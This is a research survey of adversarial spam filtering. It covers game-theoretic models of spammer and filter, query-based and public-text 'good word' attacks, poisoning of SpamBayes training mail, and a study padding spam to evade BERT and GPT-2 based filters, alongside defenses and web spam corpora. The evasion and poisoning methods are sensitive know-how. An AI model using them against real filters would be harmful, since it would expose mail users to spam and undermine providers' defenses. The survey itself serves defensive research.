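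Other developers remembered faster reactions from spammers. In Apache SpamAssassin's *Rules Project*, a page of notes by the filter's developers, Loren Wilton says that a rule posted in full to the users' mailing list usually lost about 80% of its effectiveness within 16 hours. Rules that anyone could download from the project's website did not lose effectiveness this way, which puzzled him. He gives no measurements. If he was right, how easily spammers could get a rule mattered less than whether something drew their attention to it.

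Keeping a filter secret didn't prevent adaptation either. Some filters share fingerprints of known spam and block any message that matches, so spammers began adding random text to make each copy different. According to Apache SpamAssassin's *Wouldn't a secret ruleset work better?*, SpamAssassin's developers learned from a spamming program's documentation that its makers had added this feature to beat AOL's secret fingerprint filter. The developers had assumed that the targets were Razor and other open systems. They think the spammers worked out how AOL's filter functioned by trial and error, possibly using test accounts. Even a decline that comes soon after a public rule may therefore be a response to a private filter.

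### Takedowns, payments and sender authentication

Some of the largest changes in spam came from measures that didn't depend on recognizing spam messages. In November 2008, internet providers disconnected McColo, a US web host, after the journalist Brian Krebs showed them evidence of suspicious activity on its network. McColo housed the control servers for botnets, which are networks of infected computers. Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels bounce back* (2008) attributes more than 75% of the world's spam to those botnets.

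Spamhaus, which maintains widely used blocklists, saw attempts to deliver spam fall by about 60% after the takedown. Other reports of the drop ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus suggests that the low figures came from places that counted spam only after a blocklist had already refused the worst senders. By December, spam was back to between just under half and two-thirds of its earlier level, depending on the company counting. It had fully recovered by the second half of March 2009, four months after the takedown, according to Google figures in Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009).

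Not every inbox benefited from the McColo shutdown. Virus Bulletin's *McColo shutdown not felt the same by all recipients* (2009) reports that Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge studied mail arriving at a British internet provider and found that some filtering methods became less effective after the shutdown. A filter's catch rate can fall even if the filter doesn't change. For example, if 60 of every 100 spam messages are easy to catch, a filter that stops all of those and half of the other 40 catches 80%. If a takedown eliminates the easy 60, the same filter catches only 50%, though the same 20 messages still reach the user.

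Total volume is an equally poor measure of how well filters work. Kreibich, Kanich and colleagues (2008) point out in *On the Spam Campaign Trail* that filtering forces spammers to send more messages to stay profitable. Better filters can therefore increase the amount of spam sent while reducing the amount people see.

Defenders can also block the payments that make spam profitable. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko et al., 2011) followed links in current spam to the shops behind them and placed test orders. Three banks handled the payments for about 95% of the spam-advertised drugs, replica goods and software in the study. The study used spam samples to trace the sellers, not to train a filter. A spammer can reword a message in minutes, but a shop that loses its bank has to find another that will accept a risky customer.

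*Priceless* (McCoy and colleagues, 2012) tracked sellers' banking relationships over two years as brand owners and card networks acted on this weakness. Complaints got many merchant accounts closed, and sellers of counterfeit software suffered most. Shops adapted to this measure too, by changing banks and screening buyers more carefully, but this adaptation was slower and more expensive. Neither study measured the effect on how much spam people received. Kaspersky figures cited by Wang and colleagues show spam's share of email falling steadily through 2012 to a five-year low. But the Rustock botnet, one of the largest senders, had lost its control servers in March 2011, and nobody has cleanly separated the effect of that loss from the effect of the account closures.

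Sender authentication lets a receiving server check that a message comes from the domain it names. Microsoft released one such system, SenderID, in 2004. Goodman and colleagues report that spammers at first used it more than legitimate senders did, because they could register new domains and authenticate mail from them. By 2007, almost 40% of legitimate mail complied with SenderID. The main benefit was indirect, since a filter can safely trust a known sender only if others can't easily impersonate it.

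Since February 2024, Gmail and Yahoo have required bulk senders to authenticate their mail, offer one-click unsubscription from marketing messages and keep spam complaints low. Gmail applied the rules to anyone sending it about 5,000 messages a day. Microsoft introduced similar authentication requirements for its consumer mail services in May 2025. Google reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024. This shows that senders complied or that Gmail rejected their mail, but it doesn't show that spam fell by 65%, because spammers can authenticate their own domains.

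Kaspersky's yearly estimates changed little over the same period. Spam made up about 46% of email in 2023, 47% in 2024 and 45% in 2025. The share has fallen much further since 2009, when it was about 85%. There were roughly 570 spam emails for every 100 legitimate ones in 2009 and about 80 in 2025, still several times the 11 or so in 1998.

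## Spam filtering as a game between filter and spammer

Spammers' reactions to a filter are hard to separate from other changes in their trade using records of old spam, but a mathematical model can isolate them if its assumptions are close enough to reality. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game between a player who designs a filter and one who rewrites spam to get past it, each weighing costs against rewards. The spammer's costs matter most for judging public datasets, because they determine whether beating a filter is worth the trouble.

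### The price of a disguise

The filter in the model is naive Bayes, then the standard kind for spam. It treats a message as a list of features, such as the presence or absence of each word, and learns from labeled mail how common each feature is in spam and in ham. Every feature gets a weight:

weight = ln [ P(feature | spam) / P(feature | ham) ]

A word ten times as common in spam as in ham has a weight of ln 10, or about 2.3, and a word ten times as common in ham has a weight of −2.3. The filter adds up the weights as if the features occurred independently of one another, which is the "naive" part:

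score = ln [ P(spam) / P(ham) ] + sum of the weights − threshold

The filter blocks any message that scores above 0. The odds of spam needed to score above 0 depend on how heavily the designer penalizes each kind of mistake. In Dalvi and colleagues' experiments, a correct classification earns one point and a missed spam message loses one. If blocking a legitimate message loses 10 points, the filter should block only messages that are more than 5.5 times as likely to be spam as legitimate. If it loses 1,000 points, the required ratio rises to about 500.

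The spammer can change features, but each change has a cost. An advertisement stuffed with irrelevant words may sell less, for example. The spammer therefore looks for the cheapest set of changes that lowers the score to 0 or less, and uses it only if

total cost of the changes < gain from getting the message delivered

In an invented example, a message contains two words typical of spam, with weights of 2.0 and 1.5. Leaving aside the threshold and the overall proportion of spam, it scores 3.5 and the filter blocks it. The spammer gains 5 if the message is delivered and loses 1 for each word added. The spammer knows three words typical of ham, with weights of −1.5, −1.0 and −1.0. Adding all three lowers the score to 0, so the message gets through and the spammer's net gain is 2. The spammer then studies a published collection of ham and finds words with weights of −1.75 each. Adding two of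 these to the original message gets it through, which raises the net gain to 3.

Now suppose the designer changes the filter so that no word can have a weight below −0.6. Five added words lower the score by only 3.0, so the spammer needs six. Adding them costs 6 and the message is worth 5, so the spammer can still get through but would lose money. If five words had been enough, the spammer would only have broken even, and in the model would not have bothered. The limit can also block more legitimate mail, because good words also help legitimate mail get through. A pharmacist's email that contains the same two suspicious words would now need six good words to pass the filter.

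### A filter that anticipates the disguise

Dalvi and colleagues took a different approach and made the filter work backwards from the disguise. For each incoming message *y*, it estimates how often spam would look like *y* after the spammer had finished with it:

P(*y* | spam, after disguise) = sum of P(*x* | spam) over every spam message *x* that the spammer would send as *y*

The sum includes *y* itself if the spammer would send it unchanged, either because it already passes the filter or because no disguise is worth making.

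Suppose one in a million legitimate messages contains exactly the words of a disguised advertisement, and the original advertisement makes up one in a thousand spam messages. If the spammer disguises every copy the same way, the disguised text is at least a thousand times as common in spam as in legitimate mail. The anticipating filter would block it even if the ordinary filter gave it a score of 0.

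This calculation can make the filter treat a blatant advertisement as ham. If the spammer could easily have disguised the advertisement, the formula gives a probability of zero that any spammer would send it undisguised. Dalvi and colleagues report that some legitimate messages blocked by the ordinary filter now get through as a result. But the original advertisement would also get through if a careless spammer sent it. Spammers kept using old tricks for years, so a mail provider would probably have to run an ordinary filter alongside this one.

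Dalvi and colleagues tested the idea on two collections. Ling-Spam has 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. Email-Data has 642 messages about conferences and jobs and 789 spam messages. They made delivery worth 20 to the spammer and tried three disguises. In the simplest, the spammer added words at a cost of 1 each. In the second, added words cost 0.1 per character, so longer words cost more. In the third, the spammer could only replace words with synonyms from a lexical database, at a cost of 1 each.

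The table shows how many of the 481 Ling-Spam spam messages got through when blocking a legitimate message lost 10 points.

| Disguise | Missed by ordinary filter | Missed by anticipating filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not reported |
| Added words, priced per word | 481 | 93 |
| Added words, priced per character | 477 | 94 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 |

When spammers added words to their messages, the ordinary filter became useless, while the anticipating filter did as well as the ordinary one had done on undisguised spam. Spam disguised with synonyms was harder to catch, probably because synonyms replace the suspicious words, while added words leave them in the message. With a 1,000-point penalty for blocking a legitimate message, the anticipating filter missed 229 of the messages disguised with synonyms, almost half. It never blocked more than one legitimate message. On Email-Data, the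 ordinary filter's mistakes on disguised spam outweighed all its correct classifications.

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the contest over repeated rounds on Ling-Spam, with the spammer allowed to add words. In each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes classifier to copy the current filter's verdicts and disguised the spam to get past the copy. The designer then updated the anticipating filter. This filter beat naive Bayes in every round, but its performance kept alternating between two levels instead of settling. Words that had helped spam get through became common in spam, so the filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate email. The spammer then dropped them, which made them signs of legitimate email again, and brought them back a round later.

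### What each side has to know

These experiments gave the anticipating filter an advantage, because the experimenters, not real spammers, produced every disguise, using the same algorithm that the filter expected. Both collections also contained only message text, so the experiments did not test features such as the sending computer.

The model assumes that both players know each other's costs and rewards completely, and that the spammer also knows the filter's weights. Dalvi and colleagues concede that this is unlikely in practice, but think each side could make a rough guess. The assumption about weights is more realistic when the training data is public. If a designer trains a naive Bayes filter only on a public corpus, anyone who downloads the corpus can count the words and work out the weights. A provider that trains on its users' private mail reveals much less about its filter.

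Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, defend a similar assumption by pointing out that spam filtering data is public. But they assume that each player knows the other's payoffs, which a collection of emails doesn't reveal. For example, the emails can show that spammers misspell a drug's name, but not how many sales they lose by misspelling it.

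These costs are also hard to infer from changes in the mail. In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2011) tried to infer them by training filters on old mail and tuning them on somewhat newer mail. The setting that represented the spammer's cost of changing a message had almost no effect on results for the newer mail, although it mattered for mail that arrived later still. They concluded that this setting was difficult to estimate without labeled mail from the future or some other knowledge of the spammer.

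A rough estimate of the attacker's costs may sometimes be enough. In a case study of online loans, Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues simulated applicants who falsify their details to get past a lender's classifier. Accuracy fell from about 90% to 61% when lying was free, but only to 72% when improving certain details by one level cost $500. It was also close to 72% at costs of $300, $400 and $600. Because the lies were simulated and the researchers made part of the "bad" group by worsening the details in withdrawn applications, this is weak evidence about real fraud and even weaker evidence about spam.

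### Where the contest might settle

In Dalvi and colleagues' model, the spammer and the filter kept adapting to each other. Later models look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues give the example of a detector that flags a computer as infected if it sends too many emails in a day. The attacker can avoid detection by sending almost none, but then earns almost nothing. The defender can lower the limit, but eventually flags too many uninfected computers. The two may settle at a limit where neither wants to change strategy. Some spam remains, and the defender may find that amount unacceptable.

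In the model of Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues, the spammer changes the spam first and the designer then retunes the filter. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, object that the designer then sees the new spam before committing to a filter and so faces only an ordinary learning problem. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues reply, in effect, that designers do retune filters after seeing new spam, and that by then the designers have already chosen which features to monitor. Which side moves first probably depends on how quickly a provider can update its filter relative to how quickly spammers can change their templates.

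The same group's shorter paper, *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning* (Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton), shows how strongly the result depends on the penalty for changing a message. In one simulation, an unaltered spam message was worth 1 to the spammer if it got through, and the spammer's average gain before any disguise was 0.19 per message. With no penalty for changes, the gain rose to 0.50. When each unit of change reduced a delivered message's value by 0.2, the best disguise raised the gain only to 0.20. Raising this penalty to 0.7 made little further difference. The longer paper also found that the penalty has to pass a threshold before the attacker stops, and that increases well beyond it add little.

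High accuracy at launch is therefore a poor guide to a filter's long-term value. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues simulated 2,300 combinations of three features, some harder for the attacker to change than others. After the attacker had adapted, the best combination misclassified about 5% of cases and the worst 51%. Even the worst combinations had accurately separated good from bad before the attacker adapted, but they failed afterward because their features were too easy to change. This fits the record of old SpamAssassin rules, where the traits that persisted tended to be hard to change.

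In some equilibria, an attacker can know the odds of each possible detection limit without profiting from them, provided the limit actually drawn stays secret. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, by Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, considers an attacker who would stay just below any fixed limit and finds that the defender should choose the limit at random. In one example, the attacker earns 1 for each access to a target and loses 120 if detected. The defender spreads the possible limits so that each extra access raises the chance of detection by 1/120. An extra access then adds an expected loss of 120 × 1/120 = 1, which cancels what it earns.

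Dritsoula and colleagues warn that their model doesn't fit ordinary spam blocking, because their attacker collects the reward even when the defender detects the attack, while a spammer earns nothing from a message the user never sees. They consider the model a better fit for malicious apps, which can make money before an app store removes them. Still, the model shows that a defense can work after it is published if it doesn't depend on the attacker's ignorance.

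### Tests on later mail

Brückner and Scheffer modeled spam filtering as a game in which the designer commits to the filter that will do best after the spammer sees it and responds. They compared the resulting filters with standard ones on four collections of real email, about 481,000 messages in total: a mail provider's messages from 2007 to 2010, mailing-list posts combined with spam from Guenter's public archive, their own mail, and the public TREC 2007 corpus. They trained each filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages drawn from the oldest 4,000 in a collection, then ran it without updates on the rest in date order.

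Brückner and Scheffer scored the filters by F-measure, which combines the share of spam caught with the share of blocked messages that were spam. Their best version did significantly better than logistic regression, a standard method, in 57 of 80 comparisons and significantly worse in 5. On the TREC corpus the methods were about equal. They think this is because the corpus covers only three months, during which the mail hardly changed.

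In Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer's paper, both players move at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. An equilibrium is a clear guide to playing such a game only if there is just one, since players who aim for different equilibria can both do very badly. Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, gave conditions meant to guarantee a single equilibrium, but Kanzow found a flaw in the proof, and the three worked out new conditions. Filters based on this game also beat the standard ones on later mail. Neither order of moves had a clear advantage over the other, with 16 significant wins for the designer-first filter and 14 for the simultaneous one.

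These are real gains against later attacks, but they don't show that the filters predicted how spammers would react. Later mail differs from earlier mail for many reasons, and a more cautious filter may handle all of them better. One of Brückner and Scheffer's successful versions is mathematically equivalent to an existing method that doesn't model spammers and just leaves a wider safety margin around spam than around legitimate mail.

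The advantage over standard filters also shrank as the training set grew from 50 messages to 3,200. A large provider has far more mail than that and can retrain continually, so it would probably gain little. Someone with only a small, aging public corpus might gain more.

Preparing a filter for an attack that doesn't come can also make it perform worse. On the provider's mail, Brückner and colleagues found that logistic regression had an F-measure of 0.957 on unaltered messages, against 0.924 for the equilibrium version. When they altered the spam as the model predicted, logistic regression fell to 0.912, while the equilibrium version was at 0.925. The predicted changes added about 22 words to each spam message and deleted about 31. The model penalizes the spammer for these changes, but it can't determine whether the resulting advertisement would still sell anything.

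### When a published dataset gives a lasting advantage

In these models, a defensive gain lasts when it raises the cost of the cheapest successful attack above the attacker's reward. If the cost stays below the reward, the attacker adapts and accepts a smaller profit. A public dataset can raise the cost by helping designers find features that are hard to fake, and lower it by helping spammers find better disguises. Its net effect depends on which change is larger and on whether the resulting cost exceeds the reward.

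In the worked example, the published ham cut the spammer's cost from 3 to 2, but the user saw no difference because the message was already getting through. Suppose instead that there are three spammers, who earn 2.5, 5 and 8 from a delivered message. At a cost of 3, two of them send spam. At a cost of 2, all three do, so publishing the ham does harm. If the designer uses the same data to build the filter that forces six additions, only the spammer who earns 8 keeps sending. A weaker improvement that raises the cost to 4 would stop the first spammer but not the other two. Because attackers have different rewards, a defense can give a lasting benefit without stopping all of them.

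Some attackers would also benefit more than others from a public corpus. The model assigns a cost to every added word in every message, but finding good words is mostly a one-time expense. If a corpus saves $1,000 of research, a spammer who sends ten million messages saves a hundredth of a cent on each. An attacker who sends 100 targeted messages saves $10 on each, which could make the attack worthwhile. A corpus would help the bulk spammer mainly if it revealed better words than the spammer would have found anyway.

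The effect of releasing a corpus also depends on what it contains. Spammers already have plenty of spam, so the ham in a public corpus may be more useful to them than the spam. A corpus that preserves headers and other traces of how messages were sent is more likely to help designers build lasting defenses than one that contains only text, because words are among the easiest things for spammers to change. Defenders can also reduce the revenue from spam, as card networks did when they closed spammers' merchant accounts.

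None of these studies measured a real spammer's costs or rewards, so they can't show whether any corpus made an attack profitable. Withholding ham isn't enough to keep attacks expensive, because a spammer can also learn which words help spam get through by sending test messages to the filter.

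## How spammers learn which words pass a filter

A spammer who wants to pad an advertisement with innocent words can guess them from public text, such as news articles or a published spam collection, or send test messages to the filter and keep the words that get them through. Studies from 2004 to 2008 tried both methods, so we can estimate how much attackers gained from published data and how much from access to the filter.

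### Guessing without feedback

Paul Graham, a programmer whose essays popularized statistical spam filters, expected spammers to fail at guessing which words would get a message past a filter. His filter judged each message by the fifteen words that most strongly suggested it was spam or legitimate, so adding neutral words made no difference. Graham (2002) argued in *Will Filters Kill Spam?* that the words most suggestive of legitimate mail are those like friends' names and terms from the recipient's work, which differ from person to person and which spammers can't know. The next year, Graham (2003) reported in *So Far, So Good* that spammers were adding random dictionary words and passages from books or news stories. His filter still caught over 99.7% of spam.

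A filter with less personal training data can be easier to fool. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu (2004) trained two filters on spam from a public archive and legitimate mail from the SpamAssassin corpus. They made 1,000 padded versions of one short advertisement. When they added 100 random dictionary words, SpamBayes accepted none of the versions as legitimate, though it marked most "unsure". When they added 100 words from a public list of common English words, it accepted 943. The other filter, CRM114, accepted none in either test. The messages had very little header information, which most statistical filters use, so SpamBayes might have done better on real mail.

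### Graham-Cumming's experiment

John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the spam filter POPFile, presented two attacks on it in 2004 and described them in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006). In the first, he added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. In the second, he sent 10,000 padded messages to a single user, each with a web bug, a remote image that alerts the sender when the recipient's mail program loads it. Whenever a message got through, he trained a second filter on the words it contained. This eventually gave him a small set of words that could get spam past POPFile.

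Feedback mattered because the good words depended on mail that an attacker couldn't read. They included the names of an English county and a hotel chain. Peters (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, suggested that Graham-Cumming might have attended a conference there. A stranger would have no reason to try those words, but could learn from the filter's verdicts that they worked.

Spammers could replace some of this feedback with public text. In the same discussion, *spam classification breaker*, Graham-Cumming (2004) said he had also collected uncommon words that appeared near his email address online. About 40% of them were "pure ham" to his filter. This was less effective than sending test messages, but it shows that Graham was too confident that spammers could not find a person's innocent words.

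Testing each recipient separately is impractical for a spammer with millions of addresses. Testing makes more sense against a filter that many people share. Mail programs also began to block the images that gave spammers feedback. In *POPFile vs. POPFile*, Atwood welcomed a Windows update that stopped Outlook Express from automatically loading images sent by strangers. But blocking images doesn't help a webmail provider much if spammers can open accounts and check their own inboxes, as they did at Hotmail.

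### Finding a nearly cheapest disguise

Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer knows the filter's weights. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how much a spammer could achieve without knowing them. Their spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, and can submit any other message, but learns only whether the filter blocks it. The spammer also knows which features could matter, such as the presence of particular words, and how undesirable it would be to change each one.

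The cost of a message *x* is measured from the advertisement that the spammer would ideally send:

cost(*x*) = sum over all features of (cost of changing the feature by one unit × size of the change)

The attacker wants a message that passes the filter and costs at most *k* times as much as the cheapest message that would pass. Lowd and Meek call a type of filter learnable if the number of queries needed to find such a message grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. The attacker doesn't have to reconstruct the whole filter.

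They proved two results for linear filters, which add up feature weights and compare the total with a threshold. If the features can vary continuously, the lowest-cost disguise changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. The attacker can estimate the weights by repeatedly narrowing the range in which the filter's decision changes. This lets the attacker get as close to the minimum cost as desired.

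Words are harder, because each is either present or absent. Deciding whether a given word can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But if every change counts equally, the attacker can find a disguise that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. The method starts from the accepted message, then undoes unnecessary changes and replaces pairs of changes with single ones until neither step works.

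To see why this guarantees a factor of two, suppose the smallest disguise has 5 changes and the attacker's has 11, with none in common. All 11 are necessary, so any 10 of them lower the score by less than the required amount. If those 10 are split into five pairs, at least one pair contributes less than a fifth of that amount. The best change in the smallest disguise contributes at least a fifth. The attacker can therefore replace the weak pair with that one change, so the method wouldn't have stopped at 11.

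Lowd and Meek tried this on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. One used naive Bayes and the other used logistic regression, which they call maximum entropy. The table gives medians for disguising one advertisement.

| Words the attacker could use | Naive Bayes: changes | Naive Bayes: queries | Logistic regression: changes | Logistic regression: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 261,000 | 10 | 119,000 |
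| 1,000 most common words | 34 | 25,000 | 12 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random words | 31 | 23,000 | 12 | 9,000 |

The typical disguise required 10% to 17% more changes than the minimum, and none required over 50% more. These figures exclude the runs in which the attacker never found a suitable starting point: 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against logistic regression. When the attacker had feedback, a list of common words worked no better than a random list.

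*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) later extended the approach from linear filters to those whose blocked or accepted messages form a convex region. The paper points out that fully mapping such a filter can take exponentially many queries, but finding a way to get a message through with close to the least possible change need not.

### Good words from public text and from queries

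Spammers would rather use one list of words for many advertisements than disguise each one separately. Lowd and Meek built such lists for the same type of filter in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005). They rated each list by how many of its words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

To build word lists without querying the filter, the researchers used four public sources of ordinary English. They first tried the most frequent words in each source, then ranked words by how much more common they were in that source than in a public archive of spam from April 2004. Adding random dictionary words made spam easier to catch, probably because spammers had already used so many of them.

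| Source of ordinary English | Naive Bayes: frequent words | Naive Bayes: ranked against spam | Logistic regression: frequent words | Logistic regression: ranked against spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters news, 1987 | 1,350 | 112 | 1,420 | 735 |
| Written English | 1,920 | 133 | 2,110 | 305 |
| Spoken English | 1,470 | 159 | 1,040 | 256 |
| Usenet posts, 1992 | 898 | 257 | 845 | 149 |

The spam archive therefore made the attack about 2 to 14 times more efficient. This directly measures how much a public attack dataset could help an attacker, although a real spammer could have used spam from any inbox instead. The best source for attacking one filter was the worst for attacking the other, so an attacker without feedback wouldn't know which to choose. The figures of 112 and 149 words are therefore best cases.

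To build lists by querying the filter, Lowd and Meek first found two messages that differed by one word, one blocked and the other accepted. They then added dictionary words to the blocked message one at a time, and counted a word as good if the filter then accepted the message. A slower method also ranked the good words by adding a suspicious word to the message and checking which good words could outweigh it.

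| How the attacker found the words | Naive Bayes: words (queries) | Logistic regression: words (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Best public list | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Simple search | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Ranked search | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The number of test messages worth sending depends on how many people the filter protects. Lowd and Meek consider it reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million emails delivered, but think even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

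Logistic regression missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes before any attack, but it was easier to beat by querying. Its strongest good word supplied 63% of what a typical blocked message needed to get through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. Limiting the size of its weights forced the attacker to use 60% to 100% more words, but it remained more vulnerable than naive Bayes.

### How far retraining helped

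Lowd and Meek then added up to 100 words to each spam message, taken from lists of 1,000 words they had found by querying the filters. The naive Bayes filter blocked 63% less spam than before when the words came from the simple search and 87% less when they came from the ranked search. The logistic regression filter blocked almost none of the spam it had caught before.

Lowd and Meek retrained both filters on 5,000 recent messages, including padded spam, and gave these messages extra weight. On a separate set of padded messages, each filter blocked at least 99.8% as much spam as it had before the attack. But this separate set was padded from the same word lists as the retraining messages. The test shows that a filter can recover from a list its owner has seen, but not what happens if the spammer queries the retrained filter and builds a new list. They could only hope that defenders would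 retrain faster than spammers could find new words.

### Poisoned training mail

Retraining also gives attackers a way to corrupt the filter. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) attacked SpamBayes with messages stuffed with words that occur in legitimate mail. Users would correctly label these messages as spam, and the filter would learn to treat ordinary words as suspicious. Using 90,000 words from public Usenet posts, they made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail by controlling 1% of a 10,000-message training set. But the attack messages were so long that, at 2% of the training set, they contained over six times as many words as all the original mail.

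A narrower version of the attack made the filter block one expected message, such as a competitor's bid. An attacker who sent 300 messages and correctly guessed 30% of the target's words changed how the filter classified 60% of targets. Nelson and colleagues proposed testing each new message by training small filters with and without it, and rejecting it if it did too much damage. In a small trial, this caught every dictionary-style attack message without rejecting any ordinary spam, but it failed against the targeted attack, whose effect appears only when the target arrives. Anyone who trains on open submissions faces the same risk, and checking the labels isn't enough, because the labels in these attacks were correct.

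### Other defenses

Personal filters make the attacker's search harder, but many users won't train one. In *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004) suggested a related approach, in which the filter would give less weight to words that a stranger could easily guess and full weight to rarer ones, such as the names of the user's friends. This would help against word lists made from general English, but less against an attacker who had read the user's public posts or could test words on the filter.

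A provider could also make some of the filter's answers random. Lowd and Meek doubted that this would work, because an attacker can repeat each test and average the results, and the deliberate mistakes harm users. Another defense splits each email into segments and classifies them as a group. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) cites two studies in which this defense resisted good words better than standard filters did, probably because innocent words in one segment do less to hide an advertisement in another.

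Designers often leave less informative words out of a filter's features, which saves computing time and keeps the filter from memorizing quirks of its training data. Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, found that this can help the attacker. If a filter keeps "money" but drops "cash", a spammer can swap one for the other with almost no change in meaning. In their simulations on Enron email, reaching the lowest error took more features when an attacker was trying to evade the filter than when nobody was.

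Li and Vorobeychik treated interchangeable words and spellings as a single feature, which often worked well on the Enron data but relatively poorly on Ling-Spam. Their second method chose the filter's weights by simulating how attackers with limited queries would respond, and it beat the alternatives on all three datasets. It also kept more features when the attackers were allowed more queries. But as in Dalvi and colleagues' experiments, the attackers behaved as the filter's designers had predicted.

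### When the filter's training data is public

Lowd and Meek's attacker never saw the Hotmail messages that trained the filters. Using only public text, the attacker could get half the blocked spam through, but this took at least 112 added words per message for naive Bayes and 149 for logistic regression. Access to the filter made the attack much more practical, cutting the number of words by a factor of about 4 for naive Bayes and 17 for logistic regression. Most of the public text was ordinary English, so withholding spam collections would have done little to stop the attack.

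If the defender trains only on a public corpus, an attacker who also knows the filter's settings can rebuild the filter and run unlimited tests on their own copy, without opening an account or alerting the provider.

A spammer's copy of a filter can be useful even if it isn't exact. In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, Tang and Li (2025) trained a simple filter on public Enron mail and used it to find 11 good words. They added these words to spam aimed at filters based on the language models BERT and GPT-2, which were trained on the same mail. When the words came after the first sentence, the share of spam missed rose from about 1% to about a third, without any test queries to the target filters. But those filters read only the first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each message, so the added words may have pushed the advertisement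 out of range. Tang and Li didn't test neutral padding of the same length, which would have separated this effect from the effect of the words themselves.

By adding private mail to a public corpus and retraining regularly, a defender can still use the corpus without giving attackers an accurate copy of the filter. Attackers then have to query the live filter again to find out what has changed.

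## Public collections of web spam

Web spam consists of pages and links that exist to win a higher search ranking than they deserve. Spammers get free feedback on their methods, because anyone can run a search and see where a page ranks. Researchers released the first large public collections of web spam in 2006.

### How web spam works

Search engines rank a page partly by how well its text matches the query and partly by how many good pages link to it, and spammers fake both. *Know your neighbors* (2006) describes three main tricks. In content spam, the spammer fills a page with popular search terms that have little to do with what the page offers. In link spam, a group of pages link to one another so that the ranking algorithm counts the links as recommendations. In cloaking, the server sends one page to the search engine's crawler (the program that collects pages for the index) and another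 to visitors.

*Adversarial Web Search* (Castillo and Davison, 2010) cites estimates that spammers in 2005 earned about $6 for a sale of Viagra and $20 to $40 for a new member of a pornographic site. So few visitors buy anything that a spammer needs millions of page views to stay profitable. The paper also cites a study that ranked 100 million pages by their links and found that 11 of the top 20 had reached their positions through link manipulation.

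### The Webb Spam Corpus

Webb, Caverlee and Pu (2006), in *Introducing the Webb Spam Corpus*, argued that the lack of public data was holding research back. Earlier researchers often had millions of pages but could label only a few hundred by hand, and Webb and colleagues found no dataset that any of them had released. One early study of deceptive links got noticeably different results on its two small datasets, and outsiders had no shared data for checking them.

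Webb and colleagues avoided hand labeling by assuming that links in spam emails lead to spam pages. They took about 1.2 million distinct links from 1.4 million messages in SpamArchive, a public collection of email spam, and ran a crawler that followed each link to its final page. After cleaning the data, they had 348,878 pages, more than a hundred times as many as in any earlier web spam dataset they knew of.

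The collection needed cleaning because the crawler had reached Yahoo's home page 4,663 times. Spammers had used links that started at Yahoo and redirected to their own sites, and once those sites disappeared, the links led only to Yahoo. Webb and colleagues removed 34,044 legitimate pages. They warned that spammers could deliberately pollute later collections by filling their emails with links to legitimate sites, much as an attacker can poison a filter's training mail.

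The corpus has two limits as training data. It contains only spam, so a developer has to find legitimate pages elsewhere and risks training a filter that merely recognizes the source. A page advertised by email may also never have tried to deceive a search engine. Webb and colleagues proposed as a hypothesis that many of the pages did both. As preliminary support, they found 137,039 links among the 70,230 hosts in the corpus. (A host is roughly a website, such as www.example.co.uk.)

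### WEBSPAM-UK and its contests

*A reference collection for web spam* (Castillo, Donato and colleagues, 2006) instead used volunteers to label hosts in a crawl of the .uk domain from May 2006. The resulting collection, WEBSPAM-UK2006, included the labels, the pages and the links between them. A second collection, WEBSPAM-UK2007, followed. Kilgarriff and Suchomel, in *Web spam*, count 7,473 labeled hosts in the first, 26% of them spam, and 6,479 in the second, 6% of them spam. Other published counts differ somewhat. Only the second set of hosts was a random sample, so the lower percentage doesn't mean that spam declined.

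The dataset's web page, *WEBSPAM-UK2006*, advises against using the labels directly for search ranking or filtering. Like Mason's email corpus, the collection was meant for research. It was the basis of a 2007 contest at AIRWeb, a workshop on search engines and the people who manipulate them, which drew nine entries from six teams.

One entry, Cormack's *Content-based Web Spam Detection* (2007), reused email spam filters. Cormack applied a compression filter and OSBF-Lua, both of types that had done well at TREC, to each host's name, the text of its home page and the names of hosts linked to it. He repeatedly trained the filters on nine-tenths of the labeled hosts and tested them on the rest. Together they reached an AUC of 0.980, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. The names of the hosts that linked to a site were the most useful single source, with an AUC of 0.952, compared with at most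 0.942 for the home page text.

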